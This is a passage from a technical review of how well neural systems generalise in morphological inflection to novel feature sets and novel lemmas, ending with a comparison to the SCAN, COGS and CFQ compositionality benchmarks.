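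A test on withheld feature sets is fair only if each feature in a withheld set also occurs in other sets that the learner has seen. This is usually true of a Turkish verb, which has hundreds of cells, but may never be true of a noun that inflects only for case, so "agglutinative" is the wrong criterion. The 2022 organisers drew the withheld sets at random and did not check that each feature occurred elsewhere, so the accuracy gap between seen and withheld sets is an upper limit on the systems' failure to combine parts.

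Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language of eastern Germany, had 240 training triples, and 77 of its 80 test items had novel feature sets. TüMorph-FST, a system of rules hand-written from grammars, got 83.8% of the items right, and the best trained system got 15.0%. Most of the forms therefore followed rules that a linguist could write down, but the trained systems had to learn them from 240 examples without a grammar book.

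### Gaps by language in 2023

In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner and colleagues measured the gap again in six languages, averaging over systems. They expected Swahili and Turkish to have the smallest gaps because their morphology is regular and agglutinative.

| Language | Gap with small training set (points) | Gap with large training set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 33.0 | 35.8 |
| German | 40.4 | 36.2 |
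| Swahili | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| Turkish | 42.0 | 52.1 |
| Spanish | 52.6 | 61.0 |
| English | 74.1 | 80.2 |

Spanish and English come last, as the fairness objection predicts. But Turkish and Swahili do not come first, and with the large training set German and Arabic both do better than they do. Kodner and colleagues took this as confirmation that leading systems fail on novel feature sets even where they should succeed.

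This evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the average over the four systems includes the non-neural baseline, which cannot build a new bundle and so could not have benefited from agglutination. Second, the Swahili data were inconsistently tagged. When Kodner and colleagues cleaned up the tags for their probe study and drew a new overlap-aware split, the gap for the transformer and the transducer was 9.5 points in Swahili, 49.8 in Spanish and 81.4 in English, which is the order expected if the objection is right.

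The cleaner tags may not be the only reason for the difference in results. The probe study also used only verbs, trained on twice as many Swahili triples and left the non-neural baseline out of the comparison. Even so, the newer result makes it hard to argue that current systems gain nothing from agglutinative morphology.

### Forms that serve in several cells

Slovak and Polish are fusional, but UBC did nearly as well on novel feature sets as on seen ones. The most plausible explanation is syncretism, where one form fills several cells of a paradigm. For example, the Polish adjective *dobrej* ("good") is the feminine singular form in the genitive, dative and locative. UBC made only four mistakes on 428 Polish adjectives, compared with 39 on 259 nouns, and more than half of the Slovak test items were adjectives.

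Muradoğlu, Evans and Vylomova (2020), in *Modelling Verbal Morphology in Nen*, found systems using this shortcut. Nen is a language of Papua New Guinea with about 400 speakers, and its transitive verbs have up to 1,740 forms. The second and third person singular of the actor are identical in every tense except the past perfective, which has *-nd* for "you" and *-nda* for "he" or "she". Muradoğlu and colleagues trained two neural systems on 1,931 verb forms and then tested them on 100 past perfectives in the second person, a feature set with only two examples in the corpus.

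One system gave the third-person form in 81 cases and the correct form in four. The other gave the third-person form in 90 cases and the correct form in three. Both had learned from the other tenses that the second and third person share a form, although this was not annotated, and they applied the rule in the only tense where it fails. Muradoğlu and colleagues think a human learner would have done the same. In any other tense, the rule would have produced correct answers on a novel feature set.

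Correct answers on novel feature sets can therefore come from joining affixes, copying a neighbouring cell or returning the lemma. German nouns make the last two easy. For example, *Frau* ("woman") is the same in all four singular cases. This may partly explain why the German gap is smaller than the Turkish one. Researchers could control for this by counting the withheld answers that are identical to another form of the same word and reporting those items separately.

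### Probes for English, Spanish and Swahili

Random withholding mixes feasible items with impossible ones. The 2023 probes avoid this because a linguist chooses what to withhold, and knows in advance whether the rest of the paradigm gives the answer away. Kodner and colleagues wrote 13 of them, each with five random draws of 1,600 training triples and 400 for fine-tuning. They tested the character-level transformer, the CLUZH transducer and an older encoder-decoder network that its developers had proposed as a plausible model of how people learn inflection. Accuracies on ordinary spelling were:

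| Language | What the split withheld | Transformer | Transducer | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | "we" forms (*tu-*), except two feature sets | 99.4% | 66.7% | 0% |
| Swahili | "I", "we" and both "you" forms, except one feature set each | 85.9% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | future (*-ta-*), except two feature sets | 98.4% | 37.1% | 0% |
| Swahili | simple past (*-li-*), except two feature sets | 60.5% | 12.6% | 0% |
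| Swahili | past perfective (*-me-*), except two feature sets | 98.2% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Spanish | future, except two feature sets | 38.9% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Spanish | future, conditional and imperfect, except two feature sets each | 57.5% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Spanish | most of the preterite | 8.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Spanish | *-ir* verbs, except 50 lemmas | 48.6% | 32.4% | 20.5% |
| Spanish | all *-ar* and *-ir* verbs | 6.3% | 37.1% | 6.0% |
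| English | infinitive and plain present (tag NFIN) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| English | the same, with the tag PRS | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| English | third person singular present | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |

The transformer passes four of the five Swahili probes. It can learn from two feature sets that the prefix *tu-* means "we", then attach it to tenses that never appeared with it in training. In *tulipika* ("we cooked"), for example, *tu-* replaces the *u-* of *ulipika* ("you cooked"). This is composition in the sense of the guacamole example, and the model had to identify the affixes itself because the data do not mark the boundaries between them.

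The transducer is weakest on the simple past, where the past perfective acts as a distractor because it shares the tag PST. It often produced the distractor or another tense, and sometimes left the tense out. On the reverse probe, its errors were overwhelmingly simple past forms, as if it had used PST but not the perfective tag. A system can make this mistake only if it has linked PST with the simple past affix.

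The encoder-decoder fails almost entirely on withheld feature sets. On the random Swahili split, it scored 98.8% when both the lemma and the feature set had appeared in training, and 1.0% when only the lemma had. Among the probes, it had some success only on the two Spanish ones that withhold classes of verbs, where the words are new but every feature set is familiar. Kodner and colleagues note that the evidence for the network as a model of human learning came from tests where this kind of analogy between words helps.

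The Spanish future is a harder test than its description suggests. *Exploring Linguistic Probes for Morphological Inflection* (Kodner, Khalifa and Payne, 2023) lists seven feature sets for it, because UniMorph tags the formal "you" separately, so each draw used two for training and withheld five. In one draw, the two were the formal "you" and the third person singular, which share the ending *-á*. The systems were therefore trained on only one future ending and had to guess the other five endings from other tenses.

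The systems learned to form the future from the infinitive, and many of their errors were missing or misplaced accents. The transducer's accuracy on the future rose from 5.2% to 36.4% when phonetic transcriptions without stress replaced spellings, though across all the splits there was no significant difference between spellings and transcriptions. The draws were also small, with 46 test items in one and 42 in another, and the transformer's best and worst scores differed by 56 points. The 38.9% is therefore a very rough estimate.

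Both systems scored higher on the probe that adds the conditional and the imperfect, although it was meant to be more difficult. Learning one of these tenses helps with the other because *correría* ("I would run") and *corría* ("I was running") have the same ending, which may explain the higher scores.

All three English probes are impossible to answer correctly, and Kodner and colleagues included them to see what errors the models would make. When they withheld *walks* and kept *walk* under the tag PRS, the transducer almost always answered with the bare lemma, the form that PRS stood for elsewhere. A person who knew nothing else about English might do the same. The transformer produced nonsense on that probe. Accuracy is practically zero for both, so only the errors distinguish a system that generalises wrongly from one that doesn't generalise.

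### Work since the probes

Later inflection studies have mostly withheld words rather than feature sets. The 2023 shared task used a lemma split, and in Payne and Kodner's 2025 splits, about ten test items in 2,000 had a novel feature set. In February 2026, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* still described unseen feature combinations as particularly challenging, but the evidence it cites is from 2022.

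Its own experiment comes close to the question. It compares five transformers on the present tense of Spanish verbs. Some treat the feature set as one symbol, and others break it into person, number and mood. Three of the models ignore the position of the tags, and they scored between 68% and 70% when irregular verbs were as rare in training as they are in Spanish. One of these three treats the feature set as one symbol and the other two break it up, so breaking it up made almost no difference among them.

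But the split withheld verbs, and all 12 cells of the present tense occurred in training, so a model that treats each feature bundle as one symbol is at no disadvantage.

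## Novel lemmas

When a lemma is novel, the training data usually contains the required ending on other words but no evidence of how this particular word inflects. A novel feature set poses a different problem, because the system may not have learned which ending to attach. Published estimates of the drop in accuracy on novel lemmas range from zero to 30 percentage points. Much of this variation comes from how researchers built their test sets and which languages and systems they chose.

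### What other forms of a word reveal

German nouns form their plurals in several ways, and no clear rule decides which noun takes which suffix. Goldman and colleagues give the example of *Kind* ("child"), whose plural is *Kinder* and whose dative plural is *Kindern*. A system trained on *Kinder* only has to add the dative *-n*, which is very regular. A system trained on no plural form of *Kind* also has to guess the plural suffix, and *Kinden* or *Kinds* would be just as reasonable a guess as *Kindern*.

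A random split rarely tests a system on the plural of a noun it has never seen in the plural. German nouns have four plural cells, one for each case, and any of them shows the suffix. If 70% of the triples go to training, the chance that none of the other three plural cells is in training is 0.3³, or 2.7%. So for about 97% of plural test items, the system has already seen another plural form of the same noun. Often it can copy that form. The plural of *Kind*, for example, is *Kinder* in every case but the dative.

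For some words, seeing one form helps little in predicting another. A system learns almost nothing about *jumped* from seeing *jumps*, because it could work out *jumped* from other regular verbs. But seeing *sung* helps it a lot in predicting *sang*. Having seen a lemma should therefore help much more where words fall into unpredictable classes than where nearly all of them follow one pattern.

A system can fail on a novel lemma for two reasons. The lemma may not contain the information needed for the correct answer, in which case a person who had never heard the word would fail too. Or the system may know the pattern but be unable to apply it to an unfamiliar string of letters. Only the second is a failure to generalise, but either can lower accuracy.

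### The 30-point drop

Goldman and colleagues re-split the 2020 shared-task data by lemma for all 90 languages and trained four systems on both versions. Three of the systems had finished in the top four in 2020; the winner was left out because its code was not public. The other was a simple recurrent network, which reads and writes a word one letter at a time.

| System | Random split | Lemma split | Drop (points) |
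|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpin, a recurrent network trained on many languages together | 90% | 76% | 14 |
| CULing, a transformer that learns to inflect from any cell of the paradigm | 88% | 63% | 25 |
| Character-level transformer | 90% | 53% | 37 |
| Simple recurrent network | 85% | 39% | 46 |
| Average | 88% | 58% | 30 |

The average edit distance rose from 0.27 to 1.18, so answers went from nearly always right to having more than one wrong letter on average. The top three systems were within two points of each other on the random split but 23 points apart on the lemma split, where DeepSpin came first in all nine of the language families compared.

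The drop depended heavily on the amount of data. On languages with 40,000 or more training examples, systems lost about ten points. On some of the smallest data sets, a single system lost as many as 95. Systems lost an average of 39 points on Niger-Congo languages, most of which had little data, and 23 on Germanic languages.

Ling Liu and Mans Hulden independently reached a similar conclusion. In *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021), they used different lemmas for training and testing and found that the usual overlap had hidden how difficult the task was.

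Goldman and colleagues argue that the lemma split is also closer to practice, because someone building an inflection system typically has complete tables for some words and wants the forms of all the others.

### Two studies that found almost nothing

The 2022 shared task pointed the other way. With large training sets, all the submitted systems scored lower on seen lemmas than on novel ones. The neural transducer CLUZH is typical:

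| | Seen lemma | Novel lemma | Benefit of a seen lemma (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen feature set | 91.0% | 87.2% | 3.8 |
| Novel feature set | 41.4% | 60.3% | −18.9 |
| All items | 65.4% | 72.8% | −7.4 |

The bottom row combines a small advantage for seen lemmas when the feature set is seen with a large disadvantage when it is novel. Kodner and colleagues concluded that the penalty for a novel feature set outweighed any gain from a seen lemma. But novel feature sets make up almost the same share of both groups, 52% for seen lemmas and 54% for novel ones, so that penalty can't explain why seen lemmas do worse overall.

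The uneven mix of languages in the pooled averages again explains the reversal in the middle row, which disappears when each language counts equally. Hebrew and Khalkha Mongolian, for example, supply 15% of the items with seen lemmas and 0.1% of those with novel ones.

The same imbalance probably makes 3.8 points an underestimate of how much CLUZH benefits from a seen lemma. The non-neural baseline can be used as a rough check, because it doesn't use a lemma's other forms and so can't benefit from a seen lemma. On seen feature sets, it scored 67.4% for seen lemmas and 72.3% for novel ones, so the items with novel lemmas were about five points easier for it. If they were also about five points easier for CLUZH, its real benefit from a seen lemma would be about nine points.

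In *Morphological Inflection*, Kodner and colleagues again found little difference in accuracy between seen and novel lemmas. Averaged over six languages, the gap was less than two points, compared with about 50 points for feature sets. A test set's lemma overlap was also almost uncorrelated with overall accuracy (0.01 with small training sets and −0.10 with large ones), while the correlation for feature overlap was nearly 0.7.

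The way these data were sampled may have hidden a lemma effect. In the overlap-aware samples, every form had to occur in a text corpus, so a lemma could appear in both training and test only if at least two of its forms occurred there. Such lemmas tend to be common, and in many languages common words are more often irregular. The seen lemmas may therefore have been harder, which would cancel some of the benefit of having seen them.

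Kodner and colleagues noted that they had failed to replicate the earlier result, which they described as a 95% performance hit. That figure was the worst single case, and the average drop in the earlier result was 30 points.

### Seen and novel lemmas after the same training

Payne and Kodner tried to settle the conflict. They took 36 languages from the 2020 data, made five random splits of each, and trained three systems once on every split, for a total of 540 training runs. Each test set is about half seen lemmas and half novel ones, so both scores come from the same trained system.

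| System | Seen lemmas | Novel lemmas | Drop (points) | Drop in the 90-language study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-level transformer | 92.6% | 75.8% | 16.8 | 37 |
| CLUZH | 92.1% | 83.2% | 8.9 | – |
| DeepSpin | 91.9% | 83.8% | 8.1 | 14 |
| Average | 92.2% | 80.9% | 11.3 | 30 (four systems) |

The systems perform almost equally on seen lemmas, so a test without novel lemmas would not show the transformer's weakness. The drop is a third the size of the earlier one, but clearly not zero.

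It also varies widely between languages. The table shows the points each system lost on novel lemmas, with a minus sign where it did better on them.

| Language | Transformer | CLUZH | DeepSpin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Norwegian Bokmål | −1.6 | 1.3 | −6.7 |
| Finnish | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Hindi | 56.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Urdu | 57.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Kazakh | 58.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 |
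| San Pedro Amuzgos (Mexico) | 70.6 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| Chichimeca-Jonaz (Mexico) | 56.8 | 49.5 | 47.5 |

Comparing systems helps to separate the two reasons for failure. In Hindi, the transformer got every seen-lemma item right but only 43.8% of the unseen-lemma items, while CLUZH and DeepSpin stayed above 95%. The lemma must therefore contain enough information to predict the form, and the transformer did not use it. In Amuzgos and Chichimeca-Jonaz, all three systems lost about half their accuracy or more. The more likely explanation there is that the lemma reveals too little about the rest of the paradigm, although the three systems could also share a weakness.

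Persian and the last five languages in the table account for more than half of the transformer's total loss. In the other 30 languages, it lost 8.6 points on average, compared with 6.3 for CLUZH and 5.3 for DeepSpin.

### The number of lemmas in training

Payne and Kodner then asked what predicts accuracy on novel lemmas. Every training set had 7,000 triples, but the number of different lemmas varied between languages. They fitted a curve for each system that relates accuracy to the logarithm of that number. For the transformer on novel lemmas, the curve is

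log-odds of a correct answer = −2.56 + 0.558 × ln(number of training lemmas),

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Putting three sizes into the published equations gives these predictions:

| Training lemmas | Transformer, novel lemmas | CLUZH, novel lemmas | DeepSpin, novel lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60% | 79% | 79% |
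| 1,000 | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| 3,000 | 87% | 85% | 86% |

On seen lemmas, all three curves stay between 89% and 93% over the same range. The three systems are therefore about equally good at inflecting new words once they have seen a few thousand others, but the transformer needs the most examples to reach that level. Payne and Kodner attribute this to transformers' well-known need for large amounts of data. They also note that DeepSpin has a much simpler architecture and learns from several languages at once.

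These curves compare different languages, which weakens the conclusion. When the number of triples is fixed, languages with few training lemmas nearly always have large paradigms, so the curves can't separate the effect of few lemmas from the effect of complicated verbs. Separating them would require varying the number of lemmas within a single language.

### Where the other 19 points went

To explain the gap between 30 points and 11, Payne and Kodner retrained their three systems on the original random and lemma splits for 34 languages from the Niger-Congo, Romance and Uralic families. Accuracy fell 16.5 points, from 92.9% on the random splits to 76.4% on the lemma splits.

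They also attributed the lemma split's shortage of training lemmas to its design. A random split with 70% of the triples in training includes at least one form of nearly every lemma, whereas a lemma split with 70% of the paradigms in training includes only 70% of the lemmas. The lemma split had 28.8% fewer training lemmas on average, although the number of triples hardly changed.

To estimate the effect of the cut, Payne and Kodner fitted curves to the replication results and predicted the drop twice, first with 30% fewer lemmas in the lemma split than in the random split, as in the original study, and then with the same number in both.

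| System | Predicted drop with 30% fewer lemmas | Predicted drop with equal lemmas | Effect of the cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 30.6 | 25.7 | 4.9 |
| CLUZH | 8.9 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSpin | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 15.7 | 13.1 | 2.5 |

The cut is a confound, but it explains only a small part of the disagreement. Payne and Kodner attribute the inflated drop to the loss of training lemmas in their abstract, but that loss accounts for 2.5 of the 19 points in their model.

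Most of the rest must come from the choice of languages and systems. The transformer and DeepSpin appear in all three comparisons, so one can follow their average drop from one to the next:

| Comparison | Transformer | DeepSpin | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 90 languages | 37 | 14 | 25.5 |
| Replication, 34 languages | 32.4 | 7.7 | 20.0 |
| Single training set, 36 languages | 16.8 | 8.1 | 12.5 |

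Leaving out the original study's other two systems reduces the drop from 30 points to 25.5, and restricting the languages to three families reduces it further to 20. Using the single training set and requiring at least 10,000 triples per language, which removes the smallest data sets, brings it to 12.5. The median language in the original study had 141 training lemmas, compared with 1,015 in the new one. The number of lemmas therefore matters a great deal, but mainly because so many of the 90 languages had very few to begin with, and losing 30% of them had only a small additional effect.

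The Niger-Congo languages are the clearest example. In the ten that Payne and Kodner retested, the transformer lost 55 points on average, and CLUZH and DeepSpin lost four points each. In Sotho, the transformer fell from 98% to zero while the other two got every item right, so a novel lemma in Sotho is evidently not an obstacle in itself. The headings for the two splits appear to be swapped in the published results by language, judging by the averages.

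DeepSpin trains on several languages together, so it may have met a test lemma in a close relative of the test language, since related languages share many spellings. On Anglo-Norman, which has close relatives in the data such as Middle French, DeepSpin scored 94% on both splits, while CLUZH fell from 71% to 16% and the transformer from 96% to zero. Help from the related languages would explain this difference, though nobody has tested that explanation. A lemma split made separately for each language would not rule out such overlap.

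The disagreement with the 2022 and 2023 results remains partly unresolved. Payne and Kodner suggest that a seen lemma may help only when the feature set has also been seen, as it had in nearly all of their test items. The equally weighted 2022 figures for CLUZH fit this suggestion, with a one-point benefit from seen lemmas on novel feature sets. This would make sense, because the plural suffix of *Kind* is of little use to a system that can't predict the requested ending.

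### A competition with only novel lemmas

The 2023 shared task used the lemma split for all 26 languages, so every test lemma was novel. The best entry, from the University of Illinois, was a transformer that can add the next letter at either end of the word. It averaged 84.3%, with scores ranging from 55.6% for Navajo to 99.4% for Khaling, a language of Nepal. No system reached 80% on Navajo, Ancient Greek, Sanskrit, Belarusian, Sámi or French.

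Without seen lemmas for comparison, these scores can't show how much accuracy systems lose because the lemmas are new. The best system scored 77.7% on French, for example, but French had also been difficult in earlier competitions that did not withhold lemmas. The organisers could easily have added a comparison in languages with large paradigms. In Swahili, they used 10,000 forms for training, far fewer than the training paradigms contained, and could have used some of the others as test items.

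A low score may also reflect spelling rather than new words. In the Gulf Arabic data, the lemmas all had vowel marks, but the inflected forms had them only inconsistently. When Goldman and colleagues ignored the marks in scoring, the best non-neural system rose from 52.7% to 80.8% and the best neural one from 84.6% to 89.2%. The Illinois system scored 83.6% on Hebrew in ordinary spelling, which mostly omits vowels, and 91.0% on Hebrew spelled with vowels.

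The results also show that accuracy does not depend only on the number of training lemmas. For 16 of the languages, the training data came from 400 paradigms each, yet the plain transformer used as the neural baseline scored from 52.1% (Navajo) to 99.5% (Khaling). It reached 93.7% on Swahili and 95.0% on Turkish, well above the 69% that Payne and Kodner's curve predicts for 400 lemmas. Large and regular paradigms may make up for a small vocabulary, at least with 10,000 training triples.

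### Novel lemmas with unseen characters

In Japanese, a novel lemma can also contain a novel character. Most Japanese verbs are written with a Kanji character for the stem, followed by characters that spell out the ending. For example, *taberu* ("to eat") is 食べる and its past tense, *tabeta*, is 食べた. The inflection is simple because only the last character changes. But few other lemmas share a given Kanji, so a split that withholds a verb from training often withholds its Kanji too.

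A neural network can't easily copy a character it didn't see in training. It represents each character by a vector learned during training and produces text by choosing from a fixed list of characters, so it has no useful vector for an unseen character and no practice in producing it. The neural baseline scored 26.3% on Japanese, while the non-neural systems, which change only the affixes, scored between 64% and 67%.

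All the neural entries replaced each unseen character with a placeholder, let the network inflect the result, and then put the original character back. For example, 食べる becomes □べる, the network turns that into □べた, and a simple program restores 食. These entries scored between 92.8% and 95.3%.

So a preprocessing step made a difference of nearly 70 points. Japanese also accounts for almost the whole gap between the neural baseline and the winner. They averaged 81.6% and 84.3% over all the data sets, and 83.7% and 83.9% without Japanese. Goldman and colleagues conclude that any test on novel lemmas needs a strategy for unseen characters. Another option is to build copying into the network, as CLUZH's developers did in an earlier transducer, but no team tried it.

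A check for unseen characters is easy to add to the lemma check. Without one, a low score on novel lemmas may be due to unseen characters rather than morphology.

### Invented verbs in Spanish

An invented word is certain to be a novel lemma, but it has no dictionary entry to check the answer against. The natural alternative is to compare the answer with speakers' responses, as two studies of Spanish did.

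About 7% of Spanish verbs follow an irregular pattern that linguists call L-shaped, after the shape its cells form in a conjugation table. The verb *salir* ("to leave"), for example, has the stem *salg-* in *salgo* ("I leave") and in all six present subjunctive forms, such as *salgas*, but *sal-* in the other present forms, such as *sales* ("you leave"). Neither sound nor meaning explains why "I leave" shares a stem with the subjunctive, so the pattern is a good test of whether a learner has picked up an arbitrary fact about paradigms.

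In 2015, Andrew Nevins, Cilene Rodrigues and Kevin Tang tested the L-shaped pattern on 107 Spanish speakers. Participants read a sentence with two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. One item gave *tú llutes* ("you llute") and *yo lluso* ("I lluse") and asked for the subjunctive after "it's necessary that you". A speaker who extends the L-shaped pattern answers *llusas*, with the stem from the "I" form, while one who prefers the stem from the "you" form answers *llutas*. Although the lemma is novel, the two given forms show how its stem changes, much as *Kinder* does for *Kind*.

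In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2026), Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney gave the same verbs to transformers trained from scratch on Spanish. They varied the share of L-shaped verbs in the training data and trained 12 models for each share.

| | L-shaped stem used | Whole form as the L-shaped pattern predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32.6% | 21.6% |
| Models, 10% L-shaped verbs in training | 49.4% | 20.8% |
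| Models, 50% | 43.6% | 18.5% |
| Models, 90% | 43.1% | 25.3% |

If the L-shaped answer counts as correct, the models chose the stem more accurately than the people did. But the people's lower score reflected a preference for the regular alternative, which they favoured for all 15 irregular invented verbs and by nearly two to one overall, as if the irregular stem were an exception that belongs to particular words. The models were close to indifferent, or leaned towards the irregular stem when most of their training verbs had it. People and models also differed on which verbs best suited the irregular stem (rank correlation of at most 0.25, not statistically significant).

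The second study, *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, broke the answers down by cell. With 10% L-shaped verbs in training, the shares of answers with the L-shaped stem were:

| Cell to fill | People | Three models that ignore tag order | Two models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", indicative | 37% | 0–4% | 47–50% |
| "You" and "he/she", subjunctive | 27–29% | 79–88% | 47–50% |

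The two groups of models have similar averages, 43–44% and 48–49%, but behave very differently. The first group learned something like "use this stem in the subjunctive", which is simpler than the real rule and leaves out the "I" form, where people extended the stem most readily. The second group chose each stem about equally often in every cell.

On real Spanish verbs withheld from training, the three models that ignore tag order correctly treated the "I" form and the subjunctive as one group. They failed to do so only on the invented verbs, whose alternations, such as *s* with *t*, do not occur in Spanish. The test therefore combines a novel word with a novel sound change, and either could cause a failure. The same objection applies to the human results. In an Italian study with a different design, speakers chose between two given forms, and about 60% preferred the L-shaped one. Its researchers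 argue that the unfamiliar alternations in the Spanish experiment had stopped participants from drawing on the real verbs they knew.

The models drew on real verbs when 10% or 50% of their training verbs were L-shaped, using the irregular stem more often for invented verbs that sounded like real irregular ones. The effect was not significant among the people, but there were only 749 human answers, compared with about 8,000 for each group of models. The people also saw whole sentences, while the models received only the two forms and a tag for the third.

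## Seen parts and unseen combinations in other tests

An inflection item comes with its two parts already labelled. Researchers who test composition on commands, sentences, questions or pictures usually have to choose the parts themselves, and their choice affects what a score means.

### SCAN: a known verb in a known pattern

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of navigation commands. A system translates each command into a sequence of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK. The language has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands.

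The verb corresponds to the lemma, the rest of the command to the feature set, and the action sequence to the inflected form. In the best-known test, the training data include every command for "walk", "run" and "look", but only the bare command "jump". The test commands include "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The verb and the patterns both occur in training, so these items are of the type "both seen".

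In inflection, test items that combine seen parts in unseen ways are one of the two easy types. In SCAN, the best of the recurrent networks that Lake and Baroni trained got 1.2% of such items right. On a random split, with 80% of the commands in training, the best network scored 99.8%.

Accuracy rose to 90.3% when "turn left" was held back instead of "jump". Both commands had appeared only on their own in training, but the action LTURN is also part of the answer to "walk left", "run around left" and many other training commands, while JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". Checking only the words of the commands would not distinguish the two cases.

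With eight different composed "jump" commands in training, the best network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right, compared with 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. This makes "jump" an extreme case of a seen part. By comparison, a seen lemma in Payne and Kodner's experiments typically had about seven training triples, and its letters occurred in many other words. The action JUMP is more like the Kanji characters that a network has rarely had to output.

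SCAN also has a test for new patterns. Lake and Baroni trained on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested on commands that need 24 to 48. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" uses only familiar words but needs more actions than any command in training. In the terms used for inflection, the command is a new bundle of known features, so only the lemma was seen. The best network scored 20.8%, or 60.2% when it was forced to produce an answer of the right length, so stopping at the wrong point explains many of the errors but not all.

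The bottom row of the grid is empty for SCAN because nobody could guess the action for a verb that never occurs in training. In an inflection test, a new lemma already contains most of the answer, as *walk* does for *walked*.

These figures are out of date for specialised methods. According to *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), its system MIRAGE answers 99.59% of SCAN correctly after training on randomly generated grammars, though it also receives the rules of the SCAN grammar at test time. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) lists several other methods with near-perfect scores, most of which need extra generated data or a purpose-built architecture. Ordinary small networks have not improved. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), two-layer transformers trained from scratch still got every composed "jump" command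 wrong under all four training schedules. Large pretrained models are harder to judge on SCAN because the commands and their answers have been public for years.

### COGS: new words against new structures

In *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) made the test closer to English. A system translates a sentence into a logical formula that records who did what. The formula for "A cat smiled" means that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. The training set of 24,155 examples has deliberate gaps, and a separate generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap.

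Eighteen of the 21 generalisation types in COGS are lexical. In one, the word *hedgehog* occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test sentence is "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other nouns do occur as objects in training, so the word and the structure are "both seen". The other three types are structural. In one, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur in training only as objects, and the test sentence is "The cake on the table burned". The other two test deeper nesting, such as "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced", with three or more levels where training had at most two. In all three, the words occur in training but the structure does not, so only the lemma was seen.

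The transformer that Kim and Linzen trained scored at least 96% on ordinary test sentences but 35% on the generalisation set, with a standard deviation of six points between runs that differed only in random seed. Two recurrent networks scored 32% and 16% on the generalisation set. Accuracy on the structural categories was at or near zero, so the transformer's accuracy on lexical items must have been about 41% (35 × 21 ÷ 18).

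COGS has a ceiling similar to the one that feature overlap sets in an inflection test. A model that fails on every new structure can still score 86%, because 18 of the 21 categories do not require one. The average can also hide complete failure on one category. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a system that scores 100% on all 18 lexical categories and fails only on the modified subject, where it scores 0%. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) describes SLOG, a 2023 benchmark that adds 17 structural categories to correct the imbalance.

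Seeing a new word in more training contexts helped networks on COGS, as it had on SCAN. Kim and Linzen normally gave each new word a single training example. When they gave each word 100, all three networks improved significantly, but only on the lexical generalisation categories. A transformer with five times as many parameters did no better than the original.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the structural failures. Kim and Linzen suggested that transformers need a stronger built-in bias towards structure. But *ReCOGS* (2023) traced large differences in performance to three incidental details of the notation used for COGS formulas, so some failures may reflect the notation, just as inconsistent tags lowered the inflection scores for Swahili. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) calls it premature to blame the architecture, because most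 of the evidence comes from COGS and its variants.

### CFQ: measuring how much the combinations differ

A sentence contains dozens of overlapping combinations, some in training and some not, so a yes-or-no check on the whole sentence is not very informative. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, instead measured how much the combinations in training and test differ. They built Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), a set of 239,357 generated questions about films, people and companies, each paired with a database query. Because they wrote the rules that generated the questions, they could record which rules produced each one.

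The individual rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules within one question are the compounds. A good split, in their view, has nearly the same distribution of atoms in training and test and very different distributions of compounds. For both, they use

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α × q^(1−α),

where *p* is the share of an atom or compound in the training set, *q* is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The exponent α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

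Suppose that the questions have two verbs, *direct* and *produce*, and two forms, as in "Who directed *Inception*?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct *Goldfinger*?" This gives four compounds, and the table lists their shares in the order who + direct, who + produce, did + direct, did + produce.

| Split | Training shares (%) | Test shares (%) | Test items with a novel compound | Compound divergence (α = 0.1) | With α = 0.5 instead |
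|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Proportions reversed | 45, 5, 5, 45 | 5, 45, 45, 5 | 0% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Two compounds withheld, mixed test | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 20, 30, 30, 20 | 60% | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Two compounds withheld, pure test | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 0, 50, 50, 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In every row, each verb and each question form makes up half of the training set and half of the test set, so the atom divergence is 0. For the second row, the sum is

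2 × 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9 + 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9 = 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847,

which gives a divergence of 0.153. The last column shows why Keysers and colleagues chose 0.1. With an exponent of 0.5, reversing the proportions would look like a bigger change than withholding two compounds, although a system trained on the reversed split has met every combination in the test. A small exponent makes it matter much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often.

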